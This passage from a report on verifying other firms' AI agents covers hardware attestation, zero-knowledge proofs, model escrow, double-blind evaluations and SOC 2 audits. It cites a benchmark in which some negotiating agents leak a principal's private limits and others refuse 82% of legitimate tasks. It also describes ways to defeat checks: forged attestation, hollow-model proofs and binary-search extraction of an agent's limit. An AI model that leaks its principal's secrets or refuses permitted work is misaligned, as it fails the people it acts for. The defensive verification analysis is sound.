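Attestation fails if someone extracts the hardware's signing key. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) showed that a person with physical access to a server and control of its operating system could extract the key. The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of $170,000. Anyone who has the key can sign a report stating that any program they choose is running in a genuine, fully updated TEE.

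The researchers forged reports for Intel's TEEs and extracted secret keys from software running in AMD's. They could also pass Nvidia's attestation while running work on an unprotected GPU, because Nvidia's check depends on the processor's TEE. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, Intel and AMD both responded that their products aren't designed to prevent attacks requiring physical access. Nvidia's documentation for the H100 also treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. Chuang and colleagues expect the weakness to last because Intel indicated that it couldn't fix current processors with an update.

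For many users of TEEs, this isn't a serious concern. A hospital that rents a TEE from a large cloud company is mostly guarding against hackers and other tenants, who can't get near the hardware. A firm checking a counterparty's agent may be in a much weaker position, because the party it doubts could own the server. That party would have physical access, as much time as it wants, and a reason to cheat. It could also use one extracted key to sign many false reports, spreading the cost of extracting the key over many deals.

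Moving the agent to a reputable cloud host helps a good deal, because the counterparty's staff would then have to get into the host's data centre or bribe someone who works there. The host itself would risk far more than it could gain by helping them. But the firm has to confirm that the agent runs there, and a chip maker's signature shows only that a chip is genuine, not whose building it is in. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators therefore verify where machines are or accept only specific processors known to be in secure places. On Amazon's Nitro system, Amazon signs the report, so the signature also identifies the host.

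The firm then trusts the host instead of the counterparty. That is usually a good exchange, unless the host is the counterparty or owns part of it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports a similar pattern across 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI systems in use. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already have in production, but they are ready to use only if the company running the system cooperates.

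### How zero-knowledge proofs work

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that someone carried out a computation as stated, and it hides the computation's private inputs. It relies on mathematics rather than a chip's secrets, so it holds regardless of who owns the machine.

The supplier first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, a short fingerprint that it can't later match to different weights. When the agent answers a request, the supplier produces a proof that the committed weights turn that input into that output. The insurer checks the proof on an ordinary computer, usually within a few seconds, and learns nothing about the weights.

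The largest part of a language model's work is multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck can quickly check the total a supplier claims for such a sum, without the supplier showing all the terms. The supplier and the checker go through a series of rounds, each of which halves the number of terms in question, so a sum of about a billion terms takes about 30 rounds (2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion).

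In each round, the supplier states a short formula and the checker tests it at a random point. If the total is false, the supplier has to state a false formula at some stage. A false formula agrees with the true one at very few points, at most three if both are cubic. Since the checker chooses from an enormous range of numbers, the supplier has almost no chance of avoiding detection. In practice, the supplier derives the random points from hashes of its earlier statements, so it can complete the proof alone and attach it to the answer.

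Producing a proof takes the supplier a lot of computation. The proof has to account for every intermediate value in the original computation, and producing it requires arithmetic on exact whole numbers, some about 256 bits long, whereas AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026) describes proving as several orders of magnitude slower than the computation itself.

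### What the proofs cost

Xia and colleagues collected the speeds that developers have reported for systems that prove a language model's output, including zkLLM, zkAgent, DeepProve and one from the company Attestable.

| System | Model and number of parameters | Reported speed | Seconds per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes for one pass over 2,048 tokens | 0.39 | One A100 GPU |
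| zkAgent | GPT-2 | Not given per minute | 0.30 | Server processor |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | 174 tokens a minute | 0.34 to 0.47 | Server processor |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | 86 tokens a minute | 0.69 to 0.94 | Server processor |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | 0.019 | One H100 GPU |

Suppose a long medical letter and the record made from it total 2,000 tokens. If the reported speeds hold at that length, DeepProve would take about 23 minutes with Gemma 3, a model far smaller than a supplier would normally use for this job. Attestable's system would take about 38 seconds with a model more than 100 times larger.

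The figures are not directly comparable, as Xia and colleagues warn. The developers used different hardware, number formats, input lengths and levels of security. They also proved different things. A model writes an answer one token at a time, normally with a new pass for each token. The zkLLM figure covers a single pass, whereas *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves a whole generated answer. *DeepProve* also raised its speed to 1,855 tokens a minute by dividing the work among several machines. The table therefore can't show how much of Attestable's lead comes from a better method.

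No one outside Attestable could check its figure either when the company announced it in August 2026. noze found no public software for repeating the measurement. Attestable hadn't disclosed its proof system, the total proving time or the memory required, and it called the results "alpha". The system handled at most about 16,000 tokens at a time, one-sixteenth of what Gemma 4 can normally take in. It also converted the model's matrix multiplications to 8-bit whole numbers. The conversion may not matter much to a buyer, because Llama 3 70B lost little accuracy to 8-bit compression in Cai and colleagues' test.

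DeepProve is easier to examine because its developer, Lagrange Labs (2026), released the code in June. The company says it has used the system to verify more than 3 million model outputs over the past year.

A buyer that wants independently repeatable evidence can therefore get proofs for small models now, while attestation already works with large models but slows them modestly. Xia and colleagues expect better number formats and hardware to narrow the gap. If outsiders confirm Attestable's speed, proofs would become practical for many business tasks that don't need an immediate answer.

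### What a valid proof leaves out

A proof covers only the computation that its equations describe. It can show that a model produced a record from a given input, but not that web search results in that input were genuine. It can show that the supplier used the tested instructions only if the supplier has also committed to those instructions.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a supplier can declare a large model and produce a valid proof without running a capable one. The insurer can protect itself by requiring a commitment that matches a well-known public model, or the same commitment throughout the trial and the contract. The trial results then apply to the weights in the proof, whatever the model's real size.

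### Proving only a sample

The supplier needs to prove only the answers that the insurer picks. It can commit to its weights in advance, answer requests at normal speed, and produce the proofs later. Since the insurer already has the answers, the supplier can't change them after learning which ones it must prove.

Checking cryptographic proofs for a random sample of records helps detect partial substitution, which is hard to detect from outside. Suppose a supplier sends some letters to a cheaper model, and 10% of all its records differ from what the promised model would have produced. No valid proof exists for those records. If the insurer picks 29 records at random, the chance that none of them is altered is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. At zkLLM's speed of 803 seconds a pass, and assuming one pass could cover a letter and its record, the 29 proofs would take about six and a half hours on one GPU.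 The supplier can still prove a record if the cheaper model happens to produce the same one as the promised model, but the insurer loses nothing in that case.

The supplier has to prepare for this from the start. If its agent picks words with some randomness, the supplier must commit to the random seed as well as the weights. Otherwise, it could search afterwards for a seed that fits the output. It must also serve the same whole-number version of the model that it proves, because an honest supplier that served the ordinary version could fail the check through rounding alone.

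## Can a neutral party hold and run the other side's agent?

A neutral party can hold a copy of a supplier's agent and test it before a deal if the supplier can hand over all the parts. Many suppliers can't, because they rent their models from other companies. When a neutral party does the testing, the customer never gets a private copy to probe for price limits, and the supplier doesn't evaluate its own agent. Software companies and their customers have used neutral parties for decades, though for a different purpose.

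### How software escrow works

Software escrow is a three-party contract under which a neutral company holds a supplier's code and releases it to the customer if agreed events occur. Customers usually receive software they can run but not repair, so they depend on the supplier to maintain it. *Software Escrow* (Ryan and Sweet, 2024) traces the practice to the 1980s, when customers wanted protection in case a supplier went out of business.

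Suppose the insurer and its supplier sign a contract based on Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* (2021). The supplier has 20 business days to deposit its source code, the passwords to its cloud accounts, and a description of the tools needed to rebuild the product. It makes a new deposit after each release.

The insurer can claim the deposit if the supplier becomes insolvent, closes, or fails to support the product and doesn't fix that within ten business days. It can also claim the deposit if the supplier sells its rights to a company that won't offer similar protection. To claim it, the insurer sends a sworn statement of what happened, and the supplier has ten business days to object. If the supplier doesn't object, Escrow London releases the deposit. If the supplier objects, Escrow London keeps the deposit until the two sides agree or an arbitrator rules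 on whether the event occurred.

A release can keep a business going. Iron Mountain's *IDG research* describes a publishing company that relied on a start-up's software. After the start-up ran out of money, the publisher obtained the code and hired engineers from the start-up to continue developing it.

### Checking that a deposit works

Those engineers already knew the code. Most customers need a deposit that strangers can turn into working software. Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services* sets out five increasingly thorough checks:

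- File list: the tester confirms that the files open and contain no viruses.
- Inventory: the tester looks for build instructions and lists the other software and hardware needed.
- Compile: the tester recreates the developer's working environment and builds the program.
- Binary comparison: the tester compares the size and structure of that program with the copy running at the customer's site.
- Full usability: the tester recreates the live system and runs scripts to see whether the software meets its specification.

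Escode, another escrow company, offers rebuilds both in the supplier's own environment and in a clean one that Escode creates. The clean rebuild is better evidence, because a build on the supplier's computers may depend on something the supplier forgot to deposit.

### The record of software escrow

The figures on how well escrow has worked come from companies that sell it. Iron Mountain's undated *Escrow verification services FAQ* reports that over 76% of deposits were incomplete. It also reports that 92% of the deposits examined needed more input from the developer before they would compile, and that 38% had no configuration or build instructions.

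These figures support buying verification, which Iron Mountain was selling. It also counted only the deposits it analysed, about half of the total, and the rest may have been better or worse. Its other figures differ. Iron Mountain's *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (April 2009) put incomplete deposits at 66%, while an undated directory entry for the company cites unnamed studies that found 80% to 90%. The exact share is uncertain, but even the lowest figure is a good reason to test a deposit before relying on it.

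NCC Group, a British escrow company, found that 189 of the 350 firms in the FTSE 350 share index had software escrow agreements, including 82 of the largest 100 (Out-Law News, *Nearly half of top UK firms do not use software escrow*, undated, 2009 or later). Most of the 189 had covered only a small part of their critical software.

Releases are rare. In 2008, an NCC director said there were no more than about 50 a year from 8,000 agreements. NCC later announced that releases had risen 150% in 2009 because of the recession. It didn't disclose the number, but Out-Law News (2010) estimated it at about 125. If NCC still had 8,000 agreements, the annual release rate rose from about 0.6% to 1.6%, so more than 98% of deposits were still not released that year, and the customers never found out whether those deposits would have worked.

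### Running the deposit at the start

Ordinary escrow protects a customer if the supplier fails, and normally nobody opens the code until then. Testing an agent before a deal requires the neutral party to run the deposited code while the supplier is healthy and still has secrets to protect.

Rebuild verification is the closest precedent. Under the Escrow London template, either side can order a test. Escrow London may load the code and data onto its own server, and both sides receive the report. Whoever ordered the test pays for it, but if the deposit is incomplete, the supplier pays instead. A contract for testing agents could copy most of these terms.

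Binary comparison, which checks that the deposited version matches the one the customer uses, is also a useful precedent. But if the agent runs on the supplier's servers, the customer has no program on site to compare. The neutral party could instead compare attestation measurements, or give the deposited agent and the one in use the same known-answer tasks and see whether their results differ by more than chance.

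But a rebuild test doesn't check how an agent behaves, so an agent could pass and still send claim payments to strangers. To test behaviour, the neutral party would need the insurer's 300 letters, planted instructions and pass mark, as well as staff who can tell a serious error from a harmless one. The insurer also shouldn't expect a guarantee. Escrow London's template disclaims any warranty that a deposit is complete or usable, even after a test.

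### What an agent deposit must contain

Model escrow is the deposit of an AI system's components with a neutral party, for later release or for testing. To reproduce an agent, the neutral party needs the model and its whole configuration:

| Part | What the supplier deposits | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, or access to a fixed version | The neutral party tests a different agent |
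| Settings | Randomness, reasoning mode and length limits | The same model may behave very differently |
| Instructions | The full text, including anything the software adds automatically | The copy may guess where the live agent would ask |
| Tools | Working copies, or stand-ins that respond in the same way | The copy can't finish its tasks, or finds them too easy |
| Data | Price lists, policy documents and search indexes | The copy gives answers the live agent wouldn't |
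| Memory | A saved state from which every test starts | Earlier tests affect later ones |
| Permissions | The limits and the software that enforces them | The test misses unauthorised commitments |

The supplier should also deposit the software that connects these parts and instructions for starting it. Iron Mountain's 38% figure suggests that suppliers often forget the instructions.

Current services differ in how much of this they accept. Escode describes AI escrow as covering weights, training schemas and hyperparameters (training settings). These would help someone rebuild a model but leave out much of an agent. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* covers more, including models, prompts, agents, workflows and deployment settings. It can also hold application code, document indexes and test sets. Prices start at $599 a month for one application, plus a $499 setup fee. Codekeeper copies the deposit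 daily and checks monthly that nothing is missing.

Codekeeper's $1,019 plan also includes up to four rebuilds a year, in which its own AI agents restore the system in a sealed environment. A successful rebuild earns a certificate of recoverability. But the service is designed to get a customer running again after a failure, if necessary on a different model, and an agent on a different model is no longer the one the insurer tested. The daily copies may be more useful for testing, since the neutral party could compare them to find out what changed between a trial and a later mistake.

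### When the supplier rents its model

Codekeeper says a supplier that uses a model through a provider can't deposit the model's weights in escrow, because the provider keeps them. Escrow London's template for ordinary escrow similarly requires written permission from the owner of any third-party code in the deposit, and a developer that guards its weights closely is unlikely to give that permission.

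In the simplest remedy, the supplier deposits everything else and names the exact model version, which the neutral party rents through its own account. This reproduces the agent fairly well, but the model's developer receives the test letters and can withdraw the version at any time. The neutral party should also run a fingerprint check, because it too could get a different model from the one it pays for.

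A supplier can also deposit access instead of code. Under Escrow London's template for cloud software, the supplier hands over passwords and obtains the cloud company's consent. An AI agent's supplier could similarly give the neutral party access to its account with the model's developer, under a spending limit, which would also reproduce any special settings on the account.

If neither option is private enough, the supplier could switch to an open model, whose weights it can deposit. It would also have to use that model in the live service, or the test would be of little use. If it doesn't switch, the model's developer has to load the model into a protected environment itself, as Google has done in a pilot.

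### Three places to run the copy

The copy can run on the tester's computers, at a neutral laboratory, or inside a TEE, the isolated hardware described earlier.

| Where the copy runs | Who can see the supplier's secrets | Who can see the test | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester's computers | The tester | The tester | Agents that use open models and have little to hide |
| Neutral laboratory | The laboratory | The laboratory and the tester | Complicated agents that need people to set them up |
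| TEE | The supplier only, if the hardware and code are sound | The tester only, on the same condition | Closed models and tests that must stay secret |

A tester with its own copy of the agent can run as many tests as it likes and alter anything. The supplier has to trust the tester completely, so this option is rare for valuable models. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) said they knew of no outside evaluator that had received a leading developer's unencrypted weights to keep a test secret.

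Leaving the agent with the supplier has the opposite problem, because the supplier can read the test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, a 2025 position paper, argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators especially poorly. Trask and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues that found strong signs of leaked test data in about half of 31 models.

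A neutral laboratory keeps each side's material from the other. Its staff can repair a broken tool, notice a flaw in the test, and judge an odd result. But they can see everything, so a dishonest employee or a break-in could expose both sides' material. A trusted execution environment (TEE) removes most of that risk by limiting what people can see, which also makes problems harder to fix.

### Attestable Audits

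Schnabl and colleagues designed a way to run such a test in a TEE and let later customers rely on the result:

1. The TEE starts from public software and produces an attestation report.
2. The supplier and the tester each check the report. The supplier then uploads its encrypted model, and the tester uploads its encrypted questions and scoring code.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps hidden code from interfering with the rest of the system.
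4. Only one overall score comes out. The TEE signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring code.
5. The statement goes into a public log. When a customer later uses the model, another TEE checks that the model's hash matches the log before it answers.

The last step matters most to a buyer, because it connects the tested copy to the live service.

The prototype, from June 2025, ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro system. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarizing, and toxic conversations. Nitro couldn't use a GPU, and memory was limited, so they compressed the model to 4 bits per weight. The compressed model got 51.4% of the knowledge questions right and gave toxic answers 2.4% of the time, compared with 58.9% and 2.6% for the uncompressed model on a GPU.

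The protected version was about 110 times slower than the GPU, producing 1.84 tokens a second instead of 202. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times appears to compare the GPU's cost with that of an ordinary processor outside the TEE, and the TEE roughly doubled that cost. At those rates, testing 300 letters of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $35 instead of 72 cents. That difference hardly matters, but the test would take nearly four days instead of 50 minutes.

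Most of that delay came from running without a GPU. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of a protected GPU at under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. Schnabl and colleagues also warned that protected GPUs couldn't work together on a larger model. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), newer chips largely remove that limit by encrypting the links between GPUs.

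### The first tests with real secrets on both sides

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined tried the idea with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. Instead of real secrets, they used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though everyone was on the same call.

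In August 2026, Google announced the first double-blind tests of a closed commercial model in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on a protected Nvidia GPU in Google's cloud. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI systems, tested it with unused prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own secret prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

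Trask and colleagues describe a general procedure in which each side can first share a dummy version of its material, so that the other can write code that works with it. Both then upload the real material, and nothing runs until each has approved the other's code. A side can hide parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as arithmetic, which can't send data out. Whoever rents the machine can switch it off but has no other special power.

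The pilot fell short of this design in two ways that would worry a buyer. Google couldn't easily rewrite its software to use only public components, so nobody outside the company could check all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, so the testers had to trust the company whose model they were testing.

Both this pilot and *Attestable Audits* tested models, which need only a prompt. An agent also uses tools. To keep the test private, a sales agent that looks up stock in an outside database would need a copy of that database inside the TEE. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, and with an agent, both sides would have more code to review.

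### Joint test environments

Testing one firm's agent alone can miss failures that appear only when two firms' agents interact. The server buyer's agent and the supplier's may each work well but interpret "deadline" differently. Reid and colleagues propose that when firms deal under a common agreement, it should require them to test their agents together. The marketplace or another host would provide an isolated environment close to real conditions, record what happens, and share the results with the participants.

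Such tests could show whether both agents interpret an order the same way. Testers could also compromise one agent to see whether it passes planted instructions to the others. In a larger exercise, they could look for agents that settle on high prices without explicit agreement. A firm can't learn much about such pricing from copies of its own agent, because the problem arises when agents pursue the interests of different principals.

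Reid and colleagues treat the design of these environments as an open problem. The agents would have to interact over long periods, and independent firms would need a way to enter them. The choice of host also needs care, because a marketplace that earns a commission on each sale has some interest in agents passing. If the host gives every participant full records, a joint test can also reveal more than a private one.

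### What repeated tests can reveal

A buyer that can restart an agent can find its price limit by making offers to a few fresh copies.

Take the used Honda from earlier, listed at $15,000 with a secret minimum of $12,000. Suppose the buyer guesses that the minimum is between $10,000 and $15,000, and that the agent accepts any final offer at or above it. The buyer makes a final offer of $12,500 to one copy, which accepts. A fresh copy refuses $11,250, so the minimum is between those two figures. Each further offer halves the range. After n offers, its width is

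$5,000 ÷ 2ⁿ,

which is less than $10 after nine offers. If the agent sometimes turns down acceptable offers, the buyer has to repeat some steps, but that only takes more runs.

Some agents simply reveal the figure. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* tested 13 models that acted for a principal while another party tried to get information out of them. Nine mostly resisted and still carried out their principal's legitimate requests. But when retested on new cases, models from this group leaked a protected fact in 18% of runs and a private limit in 9%. Three other models leaked very little, but mainly because they refused so much. They failed to do something legitimate in 82% of the new runs. Instructions that reduced leaks tended to increase refusals, so a supplier that makes its agent more guarded for a test may also make it less useful.

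Besides prices, an agent may reveal its instructions or another customer's details from its memory. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that someone may also be able to extract part of a model from its answers. Encryption doesn't prevent these leaks, because the tester is allowed to read the replies that contain the information.

### Caps, agreed results and dummy limits

A cap on the number of runs limits how far the tester can narrow the range. After three accept-or-refuse answers, the Honda's minimum could still be anywhere in a $625 range. But showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, more than a low cap would allow.

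The neutral party can avoid that conflict by doing all the runs itself and releasing only agreed results. It might run 300 negotiations and report only whether the agent ever accepted a loss or disclosed its limit. The cap then applies to the total results released, including those from later retests. The two sides should fix the questions in advance, because a buyer that could ask "did it ever accept $12,500?" and then choose another price could again halve the range with each question.

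The parties would need to define "results" carefully, because test output can reveal how an agent negotiates. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI received the model's full responses because it needed them to judge whether they were harmful. Full transcripts from a negotiating agent would show how quickly it concedes. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), each agent had to estimate the other side's hidden limit as it negotiated. Before releasing any material, the neutral party could have a model make the same kind of estimate from it, and hold back anything that brings the estimate close to the real figure.

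Testing the agent with a made-up limit, as suggested earlier, protects the real one even if everything else leaks. Suppose the real minimum for the Honda is $12,000 and the test uses $13,500. The buyer can still learn from the transcripts how the agent bargains, since the models in *TERMS-Bench* kept much the same style against different opponents, but the transcripts don't contain the real minimum.

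However, a dummy minimum makes the test less faithful. With a minimum of $13,500, the agent can go only $1,500 below the list price instead of $3,000, so it may concede more slowly than in the real deal. It may also have access to records that contradict the dummy figure, such as an email in which the owner mentions $12,000. The supplier would have to alter those records too, and each change would make the copy less like the live agent.

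Testing with a dummy limit also misses mistakes in the real one. In the server purchase, the buyer's staff had entered $20,000 when they meant $10,000. A test with a dummy limit of $15,000 could show that the agent stays within its limit, but not that the real limit is wrong.

The neutral party can reduce the first problem by testing the agent with many dummy limits drawn at random from a wide range. If the agent behaves well across the range, it will probably behave well at the real limit. The supplier should store the limit separately from the other instructions. An attestation report can then show that those instructions haven't changed since the test, even though the limit has.

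## What has vendor due diligence taught about relying on documents?

Large firms have long had to decide whether to trust suppliers whose systems they can't fully inspect. They rely heavily on documents, and their experience suggests that a document is only as reliable as the checking behind it, which the reader usually can't see. Relying on documents is harder with AI agents, because an agent can change every week, while the best-known audit report normally comes out once a year.

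### How large firms vet a supplier

Vendor due diligence is the checking a firm does on a supplier before and during a contract. It usually starts with ranking suppliers by how much harm they could do. The insurer might ask its office cleaning company to fill in a short form, but it would do a full review of the company supplying the document-processing agent, because that agent reads medical letters and affects who gets paid.

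In a full review, the firm sends the supplier a questionnaire, often with hundreds of questions about areas such as encryption, staff vetting and backups. The answers are only the supplier's claims, so the firm also asks for evidence from third parties, such as audit reports and the results of simulated attacks. With an important supplier, it negotiates a right to inspect records and premises, and it may run a pilot with limited data. After signing, it watches for outages and security breaches and asks for updated reports.

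The first step, ranking suppliers by risk, is the easiest to overlook with an agent. Suppose that when the contract begins, the insurer's agent only drafts records, and a later update lets it trigger payments. The agent now belongs in a higher risk category, but nobody will move it there if the insurer ranks suppliers only when it signs or renews a contract.

### What regulators expect of banks and insurers

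Banks have the most detailed duties. In June 2023, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on how American banks should manage third-party relationships. It covers planning, due diligence, contracts, monitoring and termination. The regulators expect banks to examine a supplier more closely when it supports a critical activity, and a bank remains responsible for any task it outsources.

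The guidance is not binding law and doesn't prescribe particular tests. A bank may use an audit report, but the regulators suggest it consider whether the report's scope and results are relevant to the work the supplier will do. If a supplier won't provide the information a bank wants, the bank should record the gap and look for another way to limit the risk.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has bound insurers as well as banks since January 2025. When a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, which claims payment probably is, the contract must give the financial firm rights of access, inspection and audit. The supplier must also tell the firm about developments that could materially affect its ability to deliver the agreed service. In November 2025, European supervisors named 19 technology companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon,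 Google and Microsoft, as critical providers that they will oversee directly.

Under a supplementary EU regulation from 2024, a financial firm may use a supplier's certificates and audit reports for critical or important functions, but it must not rely on them alone over time. It must check that they cover the right systems and are up to date, and it must keep the right to carry out its own audit.

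These rules suit agents fairly well, but they leave a lot to the contract. A supplier that honestly believes a new model won't affect the service might give no notice, so the insurer still needs a contract term requiring notice of every change.

### What a SOC 2 report contains

American firms request the SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report from technology suppliers more often than any other audit report. A licensed accountant examines the supplier's controls, its procedures for protecting customers' data and keeping its systems reliable, and gives an opinion on them. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, sets the standards.

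The supplier chooses and pays the accountant, and writes the description of its own system. The accountant writes the opinion and lists the tests and their results.

There is no such thing as "SOC 2 certification", though many suppliers advertise it. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, says in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that a SOC 2 examination should give as much assurance as an audit of a company's accounts. But the reports differ in scope, because each can cover any combination of security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity.

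Processing integrity concerns whether a system handles data completely and accurately, so it comes closest to what the insurer wants to know. A supplier can get a clean report on security while its agent misreads account numbers. Even a report that includes processing integrity normally gives no error rate for the agent, because it covers the supplier's controls, such as a weekly review of sample records.

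A Type I report covers a single date, and a Type II report covers a period, often six months or a year. Suppose the supplier has a rule that two people must approve every change to the agent's instructions. For a Type I report, the accountant checks that the rule is sensible and in place on 30 June. For a Type II report, the accountant also samples the changes made during the period and checks each one for both approvals.

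A Type II report can therefore provide useful evidence about an agent that changes weekly. If the supplier made 52 changes in a year and skipped the approval for five of them, an accountant who checked 25 at random would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one of the five. But two people can still approve a bad change, such as telling the agent to guess when it can't read an account number.

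The report also goes out of date quickly. Suppose a report covering all of 2025 reaches the insurer at the end of February 2026, and the insurer relies on it until the next one arrives a year later. By then, an agent that changes weekly will have changed about 60 times since the end of 2025.

There is also no standard list of what to examine in an AI system. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found in August 2026 that SOC 2 has no common set of AI controls, so two clean reports may rest on different tests. One supplier's accountant might check that staff test every new model version before release, while another's might check only who can log in to the system that runs the agent.

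An insurer reading a SOC 2 report on an agent's supplier should look for the following:

| Part of the report | Why it matters for an agent |
|---|---|
| Description of the system | It may cover an older product and leave out the agent |
| Subjects examined | Security alone leaves out whether the records are accurate |
| Subcontractors left out | The company that provides the model may be one of them |
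| Dates | The accountant didn't examine any change made after the period ended |
| Failed tests | A lapse in approving changes matters more when changes are weekly |
| Duties left to the customer | Some controls may work only if the insurer reviews records before paying |

The third row needs particular care. Forvis Mazars' *How Tech Companies Can Use SOC Reports for Vendor Risk* (2026) points out that technology companies often inherit risk from many layers of providers. If an agent's supplier rents its model, the supplier's SOC report can leave out the company that decides when the model changes.

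### The Delve dispute

All of this assumes that the accountant did the work. In March 2026, anonymous customers of Delve, a startup that sells software for preparing for these examinations, alleged that in hundreds of cases nobody had done it. They wrote as DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, and based the allegation on their own use of the product and on client reports exposed through a publicly accessible spreadsheet.

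IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an analysis that found nearly identical standard text in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type II reports had the same auditor's conclusions word for word, including a sentence with a missing word. The group that did the analysis also alleged that Delve drafted test procedures and conclusions before clients had submitted any evidence, and that audit firms then signed them.

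DeepDelver describes a product full of ready-made material, including minutes of board meetings that never took place and ten default risks in place of a risk assessment. A public page listed the client's security measures before the client had done any work. The price fell from $15,000 to $6,000 when the client threatened to go elsewhere.

Delve denied the allegations. It said that it doesn't issue the reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It described the allegedly fake evidence as standard templates. In a video on 3 April, its founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" that relied on fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context, as reported in The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

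Delve offered free repeat audits and said it was removing substandard audit firms from its network, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's coverage. One founder, Karun Kaushik, said Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Several clients, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to competitors, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

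Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. The other founder, Selin Kocalar, described this as "parting ways". *The Delve Scandal* (2026), published by Captain Compliance, which sells compliance services, quotes a leaked message in which Y Combinator's chief executive reportedly said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Delve's removal doesn't settle the question about the audits. Delve was also accused of selling another Y Combinator company's software as its own. It disputed this, saying it had substantially rebuilt software available under an open licence.

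The allegations reached the courts through a lawsuit over a data breach. In early 2026, hackers took data from Mercor, a recruiting company, reportedly through a weakness involving the open-source software LiteLLM, according to Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*. One of the resulting lawsuits names Delve as a defendant because Delve had earlier certified the compliance of LiteLLM's maker, according to a ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle article that appears to be republished from Business Insider. The complaint doesn't establish that the allegations are true, and it cites the same whistleblower. In late May, Chio (2026) wrote in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that the allegations remained unproven.

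Similar wording in 493 of 494 reports is fairly weak evidence by itself, because accountants often use the AICPA's model wording for their opinions, so honest reports also look alike. The shared errors suggest that the reports came from a common draft, which Delve's explanation about templates could account for. Identical tests and results for very different companies would be harder to explain, and a conclusion written before the evidence arrived would defeat the purpose of the examination.

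DeepDelver also admits that their own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it didn't have time to rewrite them, even though it knew that customers and investors would read them. If that is typical, a supplier may have little reason to complain about a superficial audit, because it needs the report to close a sale and the buyer bears much of the risk if the report is wrong.

### How the accounting profession responded

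Accountants noticed the problem before DeepDelver's post. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* described software companies that promised results in weeks or even hours and passed the examinations to networks of small accounting firms. One experienced examiner said any five reports from such a firm could be the same apart from the client's logo.

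The profession relies on peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm examine samples of its work. In May 2026, the AICPA warned reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers who see warning signs, such as unreasonable timelines, may select about five examinations led by different partners and compare the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If these are identical because the firm didn't adapt its work to each client, the examinations fail to meet professional standards. The AICPA also planned to contact the leaders of such reviews directly from 1 June. The article addresses a wider problem and doesn't mention Delve.

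A buyer with only one report can't compare it with others, but a large buyer, such as an insurer, may have reports on hundreds of suppliers. It could sort them by accounting firm and compare the test sections with little effort. If the reports on an AI agent's supplier and a payroll company list identical tests, the insurer should ask the accounting firm why.

### What makes a check informative

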